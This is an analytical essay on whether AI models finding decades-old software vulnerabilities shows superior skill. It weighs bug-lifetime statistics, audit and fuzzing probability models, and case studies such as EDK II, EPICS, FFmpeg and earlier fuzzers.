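No bug can be older than its code, so the true curve has to fall to zero, although the formula predicts that a few bugs will last 50 or 100 years. In the data of Alexopoulos and colleagues, the true curve starts to drop below the formula at around 5,000 days. The formula predicts that 3.6 per cent of vulnerabilities will last longer than that, but only about 2 per cent did.

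This matters most for record lifetimes. The 1,171 vulnerabilities with known origins had a mean lifetime of 3.4 years, so the oldest should have been about 26 years old and the fifth-oldest about 19. But four of the five oldest had each lasted about 5,000 days, or less than 14 years. The predicted records of 21 and 31 years are therefore probably too high, at least for software of ordinary age.

However, some of the missing old bugs are absent because the records don't go back far enough. Linux's current version history begins in April 2005, so the true age of any vulnerability already present then is unknown. Alexopoulos and colleagues left these vulnerabilities out of their set of known origins. Their data end in 2020, so no Linux bug in that set could be more than about 15 years old. In *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades*, Przymus, Weiner and colleagues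 (2026) had the same difficulty with 6,464 more recent kernel CVEs and warn readers to treat the introduction dates as approximations.

A more basic limit is that all these studies count only bugs that somebody found. The OpenBSD flaw, for example, was already about 22 years old when the data of Shi and colleagues ended in 2020, as old as any bug in their study could be. It does not appear there because nobody had reported it. Any bugs that will be found at the age of 30 or 40 are missing from today's averages in the same way, so true lifetimes are longer than the published ones.

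Przymus and colleagues use a partial statistical remedy. If a known vulnerability is still unrepaired in some version of the kernel when the study ends, they record that it lasted at least until then instead of discarding it. This works only for bugs that someone has identified, since no method can add unknown bugs to the data.

The same problem can make recent programmers look better at finding bugs than they are. In Qu's data, bugs from 2010 lasted 9.9 years on average and bugs from 2022 only 0.8 years. Qu points out that a bug from 2022 cannot yet have lasted ten years, and prefers to compare the share found within a year, which rose from 0 to 69 per cent. That comparison is also doubtful, because developers rarely used the labels in the early 2010s, so most quick repairs of bugs from 2010 are missing from the data. The difference may be due more to record-keeping than to better searching.

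### When some bugs are harder than others

Alexopoulos and colleagues conclude that all vulnerabilities in a project are equally difficult to find and that the order of discovery is random. They rely partly on a comparison of six broad types of error, such as memory errors and failures to check input. Within Linux, Chromium and Firefox, they found no statistically significant difference in lifetime between the types. But similar averages across types don't show that individual bugs are equally hard to find, because one memory error may be obvious and another nearly invisible.

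Other data suggest a mixture of easy and hard bugs. People find the easy ones quickly and the hard ones remain, so there are more very short and very long lifetimes than the formula predicts. Qu's kernel bugs lasted 2.1 years on average, so the formula predicts that 0.9 per cent would last more than ten years, but 4.2 per cent did. Missing labels for early repairs may explain part of the excess. OpenBSD's data don't rely on those labels and show the same pattern. The formula predicts that 90 per cent of its vulnerabilities would be gone after about 1,600 days, given their median lifetime of 477 days, but it took 2,655 days.

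Further evidence comes from how often people find mistakes in code of different ages. *Security Fix Dynamics* (Beale 2026), a draft for which AI models did most of the analysis and writing under Beale's direction, reports how often kernel repairs themselves needed repair. In 2025, developers corrected repairs less than a month old at a rate of 275 per thousand per year. For repairs between five and eleven years old, the rate was 2 per thousand per year, more than a hundred times lower. Some decline is inevitable because each discovery leaves fewer mistakes to find, but if every mistake had the same chance of being found each year and lasted 4.1 years on average, the rate would have fallen only about sevenfold after eight years. Beale shows that the pattern would arise if some mistakes were many times easier to find than others.

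When some bugs are harder to find than others, a bug's long survival is strong evidence that it had a low chance of being found in any given year. Suppose programmers introduce 90 bugs a year, of which 60 are easy to find, with a mean lifetime of one year, and 30 are hard, with a mean of ten. The average lifetime is four years, close to the real figure. A new bug has a one in three chance of being hard, but about 98 per cent of the bugs still hidden after five years are hard.

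A bug's hazard rate depends on how much competent searching the code receives and on the chance that a competent searcher notices the bug. A low rate can therefore occur because the code was neglected or because the bug is subtle.

Qu's figures suggest that difficulty and attention both affect how long bugs last. Race conditions, which are errors that appear only when two operations coincide in a particular way, lasted 5.1 years on average, compared with 2.2 for the simpler mistake of using a null pointer. That looks like a difference in difficulty. But bugs in the drivers for CAN bus, a network used mainly in vehicles, lasted 4.2 years, while those in graphics code lasted 1.4. Qu attributes this gap to attention, since CAN bus is niche and gets less testing, while graphics code probably benefits from dedicated fuzzing.

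One of the oldest bugs in the collection shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart. In August 2006, a developer fixed a bug in the part of the kernel that filters network traffic, but introduced another. In rare circumstances, the kernel counted one more user of a piece of memory than there was, so it never released the memory. The developer who fixed this 19 years later, in 2025, had to run one particular test repeatedly for about 20 minutes to reproduce it. Qu writes that nobody had run that sequence in two decades. The bug was hard to notice by accident, but we don't know how hard it would have been to find deliberately.

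### Why a sweep finds older bugs than ordinary maintenance

Most published bug lifetimes come from bugs that people happen to fix in a given year. A team that runs a new tool over an entire body of code draws instead from all the bugs still hidden there, which can be much older.

A hotel can measure how long its guests stay in the same two ways. Suppose that every day ten guests arrive for one night and one arrives for a month. The checkout records will show mostly one-night stays. But if the manager knocks on every door one evening, about 30 of the 40 guests will be month-long guests, because they accumulate in the building, and many of them will have been there for weeks.

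Hard bugs accumulate in the same way. In the example with 60 easy and 30 hard bugs a year, the number still hidden eventually settles at about 60 easy ones and 300 hard ones. People fix 90 bugs a year, at an average age of four years, and 12 per cent of those are more than ten years old. If somebody found all the hidden bugs in one day, their average age would be 8.5 years, and 31 per cent would be more than ten years old. About 11 per cent would be more than 20 years old, compared with 4.5 per cent of the bugs people fix in a normal year.

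This effect depends on bugs having different hazard rates. If all bugs had the same constant hazard rate and programmers introduced them steadily, the bugs still undiscovered would be no older on average than those being found. A sweep would then find record-old bugs only because it finds so many at once. When hazard rates differ, a sweep also finds a higher proportion of old bugs. That is true of any thorough search, whether by people, fuzzers or AI models.

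The Linux kernel appears to be going through such a sweep. According to Beale, the bugs fixed under its CVEs had a median age of 3.1 to 3.4 years between 2022 and 2025. In 2026 the median rose to 4.9 years, and the share of bugs more than ten years old rose from about 16 to 25 per cent. The number of CVE fixes also grew, from about 3,000 a year to more than 8,000 in the first eleven months of 2026. By the third quarter, developers were fixing code more than six months old at about three times the historical rate, after Beale's correction for better record-keeping. Developers declared help from AI in about 30 per cent of those fixes. Beale considers this strong circumstantial evidence that AI caused the rise, though not proof.

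Bug fixes increased most in the oldest code. From April to September 2026, they ran at roughly two and a half to three times the normal rate in code one to four years old, and at four to six times the normal rate in code five to ten years old. So the old code still contained many undiscovered bugs, which earlier studies of bug lifetimes could not count.

This pattern is better evidence of a new ability than the age of any one bug. If the new methods had sped up the discovery of all bugs equally, the rate should have risen by about the same factor in old and new code. Old code contains mostly hard bugs, so the larger rise there suggests that the new methods are especially good at finding what earlier searches missed. But people have also turned their attention to old code. Fixes to code more than five years old rose from about 250 to 1,400 a month, while fixes to code less than six months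 old stayed between 400 and 600. Searching places that few people had checked could produce much the same pattern without any greater skill.

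## Whether capable people had looked

Premise 3 requires that capable people looked for the bug and missed it, so the bug's age matters less than how much scrutiny capable people gave the code.

Even famous software can go a long time with little scrutiny. Secure Boot is a safeguard on most PCs that is supposed to let only approved software start the machine. Ars Technica's *Microsoft's Secure Boot has been broken for a decade* (2026) reports that it had been trivial to bypass for 13 of its 14 years. Researchers at the security firm ESET noticed that 11 old start-up programs, at least one of them from 2013, still carried Microsoft's signature although people already knew they were defective. A novice could have used them to bypass Secure Boot. The problem lasted because nobody had checked which old programs were still approved.

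### What can stand in for scrutiny

Nobody records how many competent people have read a piece of code while looking for vulnerabilities, so we have to rely on substitutes.

A paid audit is probably the best evidence that capable people had looked, because the auditors usually state which parts they examined and how long they spent. But they rarely have time to read all of a large program closely. The auditors of PHP, for instance, had the budget to examine only the most critical parts. An audit is evidence about a particular bug only if the auditors read the file that contains it.

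Many companies also offer bug bounties, payments to outsiders who report vulnerabilities. A bounty gives people a motive to search, but they choose where to look, and they have reason to start where they are likely to find a flaw quickly. So even a generous bounty doesn't mean that anyone has read the duller parts of a product's code.

Testers who use fuzzing can measure coverage, the share of a program's lines that their generated inputs have reached. Coverage doesn't show whether a line ran with the value that makes it fail, as the FFmpeg flaw illustrates. It is more informative when it is low, because fuzzing cannot find a bug in a line it never reaches.

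The easiest indirect evidence to check is the version history, which lists everyone who later changed the lines around a bug. Anyone who edited those lines presumably read them. But most edits have nothing to do with security, and experiments suggest that what people notice depends heavily on why they are reading.

### How often reviewers miss a flaw in front of them

In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None of them found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate, and those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Some developers may therefore have found more partly because they were more willing to report anything suspicious, rather than because they were more skilled.

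Those developers had good conditions. The program was small, the flaws belonged to three well-known types, and finding them was the developers' only task. Conditions are worse in everyday code review, in which a colleague reads each change before it enters the program. *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (2014) examined 267,046 review requests from ten open-source projects and identified 413 vulnerable changes, or about one in 650. Reviewers who so rarely see a vulnerability get little practice at spotting one and have little reason to expect one.

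Many code reviewers don't have security in mind. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 professional developers and surveyed 182 practitioners for *Software Security during Modern Code Review*. Most did not mention security when describing what they look for in a review, but once the researchers raised the subject, they said they always considered it.

Telling reviewers to look for vulnerabilities can affect whether they find them. In one experiment, many developers who had missed a common vulnerability during a review found it after the researchers warned them that it was there. In another, with 150 participants, asking reviewers to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Also giving them a security checklist did not significantly improve detection further.

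These results weaken premise 3 because they show that people often miss flaws they are able to see. They also mean that the model should be compared with an expert who has been told to find a vulnerability, since Carlini and colleagues gave their model that instruction. Most of the people who had read OpenBSD's SACK code were trying to do something else. But the experiments used fairly ordinary flaws, and seeing the OpenBSD bug required connecting two distant pieces of code, so we can't tell from these results whether a prompt would have helped anyone see it.

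Adding readers doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Open-source programmers often cite Linus's law, that many eyes make all bugs shallow. *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities* (Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues, 2014) tested it on the Chromium browser. Files that more developers had reviewed were more likely to contain vulnerabilities, even allowing for file size. It is more likely that complicated, risky files attract more reviewers than that reviewers cause vulnerabilities. Files were less likely to be vulnerable when their reviewers had taken part in earlier reviews that fixed vulnerabilities. So the number of readers is a poor measure of scrutiny unless we know something about their experience.

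### A hundred audits and four more bugs

The detection probability is the chance that one searcher, with a given effort, finds a given bug. If it were one in three, ten independent reviewers would all miss the bug less than 2 per cent of the time, so ten failures would be good evidence that the bug was harder to find than that. But in a large program, this probability may be far lower for a single audit.

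Suppose a program contains 1,000 bugs and each audit has a 1 per cent chance of finding each of them. The programmers fix whatever the auditors find. After k audits, the expected number of bugs left is

1,000 × 0.99^k.

| Audits completed | Bugs left | Bugs the next auditor should find |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 50 | 605 | 6 |
| 100 | 366 | 4 |
| 200 | 134 | 1 |
| 500 | 7 | fewer than 0.1 |

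After 100 audits, about 366 bugs remain. A 101st auditor of the same skill should find about four of them, whereas the first auditor found ten. A newspaper could truthfully report that the 101st auditor had found four flaws that a hundred experts missed, even though this auditor is no better than any of the hundred.

A program can work well for years while containing many errors that hardly any user will ever meet. In a 1984 paper on failures in IBM's software, the company's Edward Adams reported that about a third of the errors would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. Adams counted failures in ordinary use, and a deliberate search can find errors far more efficiently.

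Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, used this kind of model to explain why attackers have an advantage over defenders. Imagine a program with a million bugs, each of which takes on average a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours should find about one. A defender who tests for ten million hours should find about 10,000, but the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is only about 1 per cent. The attacker will probably find a bug that the defender missed, despite doing one ten-thousandth of the testing, so finding a bug that others missed doesn't show that the finder is as good as they are, let alone better.

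There is a limit to how much this can explain, though. In the example with 1,000 bugs, a detection probability of 1 per cent happens to leave the most for the 101st auditor to find. If it were 10 per cent, the first hundred auditors would almost certainly have found everything. If it were 0.1 per cent, about 905 bugs would remain, but the next auditor would find only about one. In general, if a program starts with n bugs, of whatever mixture of difficulties, and has been through k equally good audits, the next auditor of the same skill can expect to find at most about

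n / (e × k),

where e is again about 2.718. For 1,000 bugs and 100 audits, that is just under four. If a model found 40 bugs in this program, equal skill would not be a plausible explanation. The model would have to be better than the auditors, have put in more effort, or be good at finding different bugs.

The last possibility deserves attention because human auditors learn from the same books and use similar tools, so they probably share blind spots. Suppose some code has 1,000 bugs, and each person who audits it has a 2 per cent chance of finding each of 500 bugs and no chance of finding the other 500, while a model has a 1 per cent chance of finding each of the 1,000. On fresh code, a person and the model would each find ten bugs on average. After 100 human audits, about 66 of the bugs that people can find would remain, along with all 500 that they can't. The next person would then find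 one or two bugs on average, and the model between five and six. The model would look about four times as good because people had already removed most of the bugs they can find. If 100 similar models had searched the code first instead, the next person and the next model would each find about four bugs.

### Whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense

These calculations depend on how many bugs there are, and security researchers disagree about that. Dan Geer, a security analyst, said in a 2014 talk that each repair leaves attackers noticeably fewer vulnerabilities to use if vulnerabilities are sparse, but makes almost no difference if they are dense.

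OpenBSD's history supports the sparse view. Its auditors found fewer problems as time went on, which would be hard to explain if the supply of flaws were nearly endless. The RAND study is evidence against the sparse view, because it found few public rediscoveries of the flaws in a secret stockpile. If there were only a few flaws to find, separate groups should keep finding the same ones.

Mythos Preview reported thousands of serious flaws, which also suggests that bugs are dense, at least across open-source software as a whole. This is consistent with OpenBSD's record, because careful people may have removed most of the easy bugs from one program while leaving many hard ones, and other programs may never have been checked as carefully.

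A new find should be more surprising if the code had few bugs to start with. If it had 1,000, an ordinary 101st auditor has about a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one. If it had only ten, with the same detection probability, the chance is less than 4 per cent. A single find in code with many vulnerabilities therefore needs no special explanation. It is more impressive in code that has few and that many capable people have already searched, although it could still be luck.

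### Code that few people had searched

EPICS is a set of free software tools that laboratories use to control particle accelerators and other large instruments. In October 2026, Cipher, an autonomous research system built by Causal Security, found four vulnerabilities in it. The IT Nerd's *AI uncovers decades-old vulnerabilities in EPICS software* (2026) collects comments on the discovery from people at other security companies. One of them, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, says that the flaws were between 14.5 and 31.5 years old and that Cipher needed three hours and 49 minutes to find them.

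The oldest of these flaws had therefore survived over four years longer than the OpenBSD bug. That doesn't make Cipher's find the more remarkable one, because age doesn't measure difficulty. Krell explains that auditing unfamiliar software used to take a researcher months and yield only a handful of CVEs, so attackers and defenders concentrated on famous products. The developers of EPICS also had priorities other than security. They wanted software that could hold a particle beam steady for decades between rebuilds, and one of EPICS's control protocols grants access based on the user's and machine's identity without requiring cryptographic proof.

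Roland Lindsey of Finite State, commenting on the same discovery, says of such flaws, "If you haven't seen them in your systems, you haven't looked." Both speakers work for companies that sell security services, so they have an interest in saying that undiscovered flaws are everywhere. Still, neglect is a natural explanation for undiscovered flaws in specialised software that few outsiders had reason to study. Cipher started with no knowledge of EPICS, and its speed is an achievement if Krell is right that a person would have needed months. That speed shows that AI can make neglected code much faster to search, but not that people who searched the code would have failed to find the flaws.

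Neglect is harder to recognise when the software is famous. OpenSSL, a library that encrypts a large share of the world's web traffic, contained the Heartbleed flaw, which became public in April 2014. The flaw was in a feature that let one machine check that a connection was still working by sending a short message for the other to repeat. The code did not check the message's stated length against its real length, so the reply could include whatever lay next to the message in memory, such as passwords or encryption keys.

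Heartbleed was a missing length check, one of the most familiar mistakes in programming. A colleague reviewed the code before it went into OpenSSL at the end of 2011, but missed the mistake. The project had only one full-time developer and received about 2,000 dollars a year in donations, although hundreds of thousands of servers depended on it. Outsiders could easily assume that someone had already checked such important code. An engineer at Google found the flaw when he went through the code line by line. Heartbleed had then lasted little more than two years, well below the average for a vulnerability, but it would probably have lasted much longer if he had made the same assumption.

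### The EDK II flaw and the people who came close

The evidence of scrutiny is much better for an 18-year-old flaw in EDK II. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes EDK II as the open-source project that underpins most server firmware, the software that runs before the operating system loads. An unreleased Anthropic model found the flaw in September, and a Google team had found it independently using AI. TianoCore, which maintains EDK II, disclosed the flaw in an advisory on 22 October, and Anthropic published its account on 30 November.

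The flaw affects machines that start up over a network instead of from their own disk. During this process, the firmware copies incoming error messages into a 504-byte space. *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (Faisal, 2026) describes two mistakes in the copying loop. When a message is too long, the loop copies the part that doesn't fit instead of the part that does. It also puts the next piece in the wrong place, because it moves forward by the total copied so far instead of the length of the latest piece. A short message that arrives in one piece triggers neither mistake, so the code appears to work. To notice the problem, a reader has to consider an abnormally large error message, and Faisal writes that human reviewers tend to overlook this case.

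Several groups had an opportunity to ask that question. Faisal relays Anthropic's account that maintainers had revised the code four times since April 2008, security auditors had reviewed it, and fuzzing projects had targeted it. This is a much better record of scrutiny than exists for EPICS or Heartbleed. But the revisions may have had other purposes, and Faisal does not say how closely the auditors read this loop or whether the fuzzers ever reached it with a long message.

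The best evidence comes from Quarkslab, a French security firm. Its researchers had been studying the security of EDK II for several months, according to Security Boulevard's *PixieFail Bugs in UEFI Open Source Implementation Threaten Computers* (2024). They examined NetworkPkg, its networking code, and found nine vulnerabilities, which they called PixieFail. The CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerabilities in EDK2 NetworkPkg IP stack implementation* (2024) announced them in January 2024.

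These researchers were experts looking for vulnerabilities in the package that contained the 18-year-old flaw. Two of the nine flaws they reported were in the same driver, which starts a machine over the network. Quarkslab concentrated on the driver's code for IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system. According to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026), developers had copied the faulty code into the IPv6 code in November 2010, which is why early reports gave the flaw's age as 16 years. Quarkslab's researchers therefore came very close to a copy of the mistake but did not report it.

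The people who found the PixieFail flaws were also looking for much the same kind of error as the 18-year-old flaw. In several of the PixieFail flaws, the firmware doesn't check the length stated in an incoming message, so it copies or reads more than it should. This makes it hard to argue that people didn't understand this type of flaw. It also shows that capable people can miss one example of a familiar mistake while finding others nearby.

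How much Quarkslab's failure shows depends on how hard its team looked, and Quarkslab calls its own work "a cursory inspection". That quick look found nine vulnerabilities in the package, so there were probably more. Other parts of this kind of firmware have had many too. In *New Windows/Linux Firmware Attack*, Schneier relays a report of two dozen newly discovered vulnerabilities, some possibly decades old, involving the logo images shown when a computer starts. This kind of firmware seems to have so many vulnerabilities that even a searcher no more skilled than Quarkslab's team could expect to find some that the team had missed.

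The Hacker News reports that NetworkPkg had been without a designated maintainer since mid-2023, before the PixieFail disclosure. In February 2026, TianoCore ranked it as the most urgent of its unmaintained packages. After PixieFail, nobody was clearly responsible for searching the rest of NetworkPkg for similar errors, as OpenBSD's auditors would have done in their own code. A systematic check of every place where the package copies network data might well have exposed the older flaw.

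But the absence of a maintainer can explain only the last three of the 18 years. Over the whole period, capable people did look at this code, and at least one expert team searched right beside the flaw. The first half of premise 3 is therefore fairly well supported for EDK II but has little support for EPICS. It remains uncertain whether the people who missed the flaw were capable of finding it. Researchers could test this by giving the old driver to firmware specialists who had not heard of the flaw and asking them to spend a week looking for vulnerabilities. If half of them found it, the flaw's 18 years undetected would be better explained by how people had spent their time than by the limits of their ability.

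## Earlier tools that found decades-old bugs

Before language models could audit code, much simpler programs exposed bugs that had survived for decades, and programmers found some even older ones by accident. This history gives good reason to doubt the further claim in premise 3 that people missed the bug because finding it was beyond their ability.

| Year | How the bug came to light | Where it was | Approximate age |
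|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | A developer investigated crashes | Directory code in BSD systems | 25 years (disputed) |
| 2008 | A developer tested a new memory allocator | yacc, a programming tool | 33 years |
| 2008 | Symbolic execution | Basic Unix commands | over 15 years |
| 2013 | Static analysis | X.Org's font code | 22 years |
| 2019 | Coverage-guided fuzzing | Linux USB drivers | over 13 years |
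| 2020 | Random characters | Unix utilities | 26 years |
| 2024 | Fuzzing with AI-written test code | OpenSSL | about 20 years |

The table shows that a method can find a decades-old bug without anything like an expert's understanding. It lists only successes, so readers can't use it to estimate how often a new method finds such a bug.

### Random characters

Fuzzing began in the late 1980s, when a researcher logged in to his office computer over a phone line during a thunderstorm and noise on the line kept adding stray characters to his commands. He expected the noise but was surprised that it crashed standard programs. Miller, Fredriksen and So investigated this in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1989). They wrote a program that generated random characters, fed its output to 88 utilities on several versions of Unix, and counted a failure whenever a utility crashed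 or stopped responding. Between 25 and 33 per cent of the utilities failed on each version, including versions that had gone through commercial testing.

In *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*, Miller, Zhang and Heymann (2021) repeated the tests in 2020, thirty years after the originals, and still found failures in 12 per cent of utilities on Linux, 16 per cent on macOS and 19 per cent on FreeBSD. Bugs in three of the utilities, ctags, checknr and zsh, appeared to date from 1994, which would make them about 26 years old, a year younger than the OpenBSD flaw.

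At least two of the three bugs are easy to understand. The utility ctags, which builds an index of a program's source code, copied text without checking that it would fit, although a loop a few lines later did check. The utility checknr, which looks for mismatched opening and closing marks in documents, kept a list of open marks with room for 100 and never checked whether the list was full. A competent programmer looking for mistakes in either piece of code would probably have seen the problem. The bugs most likely lasted a quarter of a century because few people thought to audit such minor programs.

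A small change to an old method can expose more bugs. Trail of Bits' *Fuzzing Like It's 1989* (2018) ran the original tools on 81 utilities in Ubuntu 18.04, a version of Linux, and 2 per cent failed. Miller and colleagues tested a later update of the same version and found the 12 per cent failure rate. The two sets of utilities were not identical, but Miller's team also used much larger files. Their earlier tests had stopped at 100 kilobytes, and nine of the utilities that failed in 2020 needed more than that to fail. It took 4.8 megabytes of random text to fill the list in checknr, though someone reading the code could have noticed the missing check at a glance.

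### Rules and equations

In late 2013 the developers of X.Org, the software that draws windows on many Unix and Linux desktops, scanned their font code with a free static analyser called cppcheck. It warned that one line read text without limiting its length. Coopersmith (2014) explains in *X.Org Security Advisory* that a font file with an overlong name could overflow a space meant for 100 characters. On some systems, this might have let an ordinary user take full control of the machine. The mistake dated from May 1991. The developers fixed it by limiting the read to 99 characters.

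The rule behind the warning applies to any program that reads text this way, and a C programmer can learn it in minutes. The analyser's advantage was applying the rule to every line, though people still had to work out whether the warning mattered.

Symbolic execution, a more sophisticated method, treats a program's input as an unknown, as in algebra, and works out which values would cause an error. Suppose a program reads a number x, stops unless x is greater than 100, and then divides by x − 4,000. The tool follows both outcomes of the first check and records that the program reaches the division only if x > 100. At the division, it uses an equation solver to check whether any such x would make the divisor zero. The solver returns 4,000, which crashes the program. A fuzzer that picked 32-bit numbers at random would need about four billion tries on average to find it.

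*KLEE* (Cadar, Dunbar and Engler, 2008) applied this method to 452 programs and found 56 serious bugs. Ten were in Coreutils, the basic commands used on millions of Unix systems, and three of those had gone unnoticed for over 15 years. The ten outnumbered all the crashing bugs reported in Coreutils from 2006 through 2008.

Cadar and colleagues did say that their tool, KLEE, had outdone people, but they based this on a direct measurement of test coverage, not on the age of the bugs. In about 89 hours, KLEE generated tests that covered 16.8 percentage points more of the Coreutils code than the tests the Coreutils developers had written over fifteen years. This is good evidence that KLEE was better than those developers at covering code with tests, but not that it was a better programmer.

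The method is seriously limited by the number of possible paths through a program, which doubles with each independent yes-or-no choice. Thirty choices produce about a billion paths. Even for a tiny command that prints a computer's identifier, KLEE had 95,982 unfinished paths in memory at one point.

### Bugs that people found by accident

In 2008, two OpenBSD developers found errors about as old as the one Mythos Preview later found, or older. Marc Balmer was investigating unexplained crashes in Samba, a file-sharing program, when he found a mistake in the code that BSD systems use to read directories. Balmer (2008) explains in *Seekdir Bug* that if the first entry in a block had been deleted and a program tried to return to the second, it could end up at the third. According to Datamation, the mistake dated back to 4.2BSD, released in 1983. But Lambert (2008) argues in *25 Year old BSD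 bug* that the code was correct until 4.4BSD changed the data structures around it, which would make the bug about 15 years old.

Two months later, Otto Moerbeek fixed a bug in yacc that he traced back to Sixth Edition Unix, released in 1975. Yacc generates parsers, the parts of programs that work out the structure of their input. IT World Canada reports that a user had told Moerbeek that large C++ projects sometimes failed to compile on one kind of computer. Moerbeek was testing a new version of the memory allocator, the code that gives programs the memory they ask for, which was better at catching programs that strayed outside their memory. According to OpenBSD's log, the parser went out of bounds only in the rare case that its working space was completely full when it applied an empty grammar rule.

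This bug was 33 years old, six years older than the flaw that Mythos found in OpenBSD. The new allocator exposed the error, so its discovery is weak evidence that Moerbeek was a better programmer than everyone who had read yacc since 1975. Datamation draws a similar lesson, that reviewers will miss many bugs until they examine the code together with other code that interacts with it.

Neither developer had set out to audit the code that contained the bug, and as far as the reports show, nobody else had searched it for such errors. The two cases are therefore weak evidence about the limits of expert auditors. They do show that an error can last for decades in code that skilled people use every day and then be found during an ordinary investigation.

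### How coverage-guided fuzzing works

Random characters seldom get far into a program that expects a particular format, because the program rejects them immediately. Coverage-guided fuzzing gets further by recording which parts of the program each input reaches. The tester supplies a few valid files, and the fuzzer makes small random changes to them. If a changed file reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and changes it again. Otherwise it usually discards the file. After millions of rounds, the fuzzer has collected files that reach deep into the program.

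Suppose a program crashes only if a file starts with four particular bytes. Each byte has 256 possible values, so a random file has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of causing the crash. If the program checks the bytes one at a time, a file with the right first byte reaches new code, and the fuzzer keeps it. A fuzzer that changes one of the four bytes at random on each try then needs about 1,024 tries to get each byte right, or about 4,000 in total. But if the program compares all four bytes in one step, a file with three correct bytes reaches no more code than a file with none, so the fuzzer again needs billions of tries.

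Alexopoulos and colleagues date the widespread use of these fuzzers on open-source software to around 2016. Linux developers had learned of AFL, one of the best-known fuzzers, in 2015. The first talk on syzkaller, which fuzzes operating system kernels, was in 2016, and Google launched OSS-Fuzz, which continuously fuzzes open-source projects, at the end of that year.

The new fuzzers soon found old bugs. Among the vulnerabilities whose origins Alexopoulos and colleagues knew, two of the five longest-lived were in Linux's USB drivers. Both had lasted more than 13 years before syzkaller exposed them. People also found more bugs in these drivers each time they changed the approach. One researcher reported a batch of USB vulnerabilities in 2017 and a second batch in 2019. Another team then built a fuzzer that imitated USB devices and found more vulnerabilities in kernel versions that had already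 been fuzzed extensively.

OSS-Fuzz records show the same effect on a larger scale. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (Keller, Meyers and Meneely, 2023) examined 44,102 of the service's reports. In 94.6 per cent of 562 projects, the fuzzers found fewer bugs over time. But of the 8,114 bugs whose origin the researchers could trace, 47 per cent were already in the code when the project adopted fuzzing. Without those bugs, discoveries declined in only 51.9 per cent of projects, about what you would expect if there were no overall trend. Much of the decline therefore seems to have come from fuzzers using up a backlog of old bugs.

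Keller and colleagues also found that the median bug had lasted 324 days. They take this as a sign that fuzzing shortens lifetimes, because an earlier study reported 438 days for security bugs. The comparison is weak, since only 21 per cent of the OSS-Fuzz reports concerned security and fuzzers may find easier bugs.

Alexopoulos and colleagues looked for an effect of fuzzing on the lifetimes of Linux vulnerabilities and found none. They expected lifetimes to rise at first, as fuzzers exposed very old bugs, and then fall once fuzzers were catching new bugs quickly. Memory errors, the main target of fuzzing, should have shown this pattern most clearly, but their lifetimes followed much the same trend as those of other vulnerabilities.

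The researchers suggest that the first stage never ended, because testers kept inventing new kinds of fuzzing that exposed more old bugs. Their data may also understate the benefit of fuzzing, because the study did not count bugs without a CVE number. Developers had fixed more than 3,000 Linux bugs that syzkaller found, but most never received a number, in some cases because the fix came before the next release. If the first explanation is right, a program described as thoroughly fuzzed has been tested only with the kinds of fuzzing known at the time.

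### Why fuzzers missed the FFmpeg flaw

The 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw is almost impossible to find by one method and much easier to find by another. FFmpeg decodes H.264 video in blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, and each slice of a frame is a run of these blocks. When FFmpeg smooths the edges between blocks, it sometimes needs to look at a neighbouring block, but only if that block belongs to the same slice. Carlini and colleagues explain that it checks this with a table listing the slice number of every block.

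Each entry in the table has 16 bits, so it can hold numbers from 0 to 65,535. FFmpeg first fills the table with 65,535 to mean that the position doesn't belong to a slice yet. But the slice counter has 32 bits and no upper limit, so if a frame contains 65,536 slices, numbered from 0, the last one is also number 65,535. A block in that slice at the edge of the picture has no neighbour on one side, but the table still contains 65,535 for the empty position. Because this matches the slice's number, FFmpeg treats the missing neighbour as real and writes outside the proper area of memory.

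A fuzzer that starts from ordinary video is extremely unlikely to produce such a frame. Suppose a fuzzer starts with one slice and has a 99.9 per cent chance of adding each further valid slice, which is very generous. Its chance of adding the other 65,535 without a failure is

0.999^65,535 ≈ 3 × 10^−29.

If it had tried a billion files per second since the Big Bang, it would have had just over a 1 per cent chance of success.

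Coverage feedback hardly helps, because a frame with 5,000 slices can run the same lines of code as a frame with 500. AFL also records roughly how often each step runs, but puts all counts of 128 or more in the same group. The five million automated runs of the faulty line were therefore a less thorough test than they sound.

A person reading the code, by contrast, has to notice that a 32-bit counter supplies the numbers for a 16-bit table, and then ask what happens when the counter reaches the reserved value. This takes care and some knowledge of how programs store numbers, but thinking about slice 65,535 is no harder than thinking about slice 5.

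So the fuzzers' failure to find the flaw is almost no evidence of how hard it was for people to find. Only the human reviewers' failure is relevant to premise 3, and nobody knows how many of them read this part of FFmpeg while looking for vulnerabilities.

### Why more fuzzing doesn't find everything

In a study published in 2020, Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk ran two fuzzers on nearly 300 open-source programs to see how the results of fuzzing grow with computing power. With twice as many machines, a tester can find the same bugs in half the time. But to find more bugs in the same time, the tester may have to double the number of machines for each additional bug.

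Suppose, for example, that a random input has a one in a million chance of triggering the easiest bug in a program, and that each subsequent bug is half as likely to be triggered as the one before. A fuzzer that tests a million inputs a day would take one day on average to find the easiest bug, nearly three years to find the eleventh, and almost 2,900 years to find the twenty-first. After the first few years, running it for another decade would probably find few more bugs.

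A method that doesn't depend on random inputs can find the remaining bugs in a completely different order. The twenty-first bug on the fuzzer's list might be the easiest to find with a static analyser or by reading the code attentively. A new method often exposes many old bugs when people first use it because some of the bugs that earlier methods missed are easy to find with the new one.

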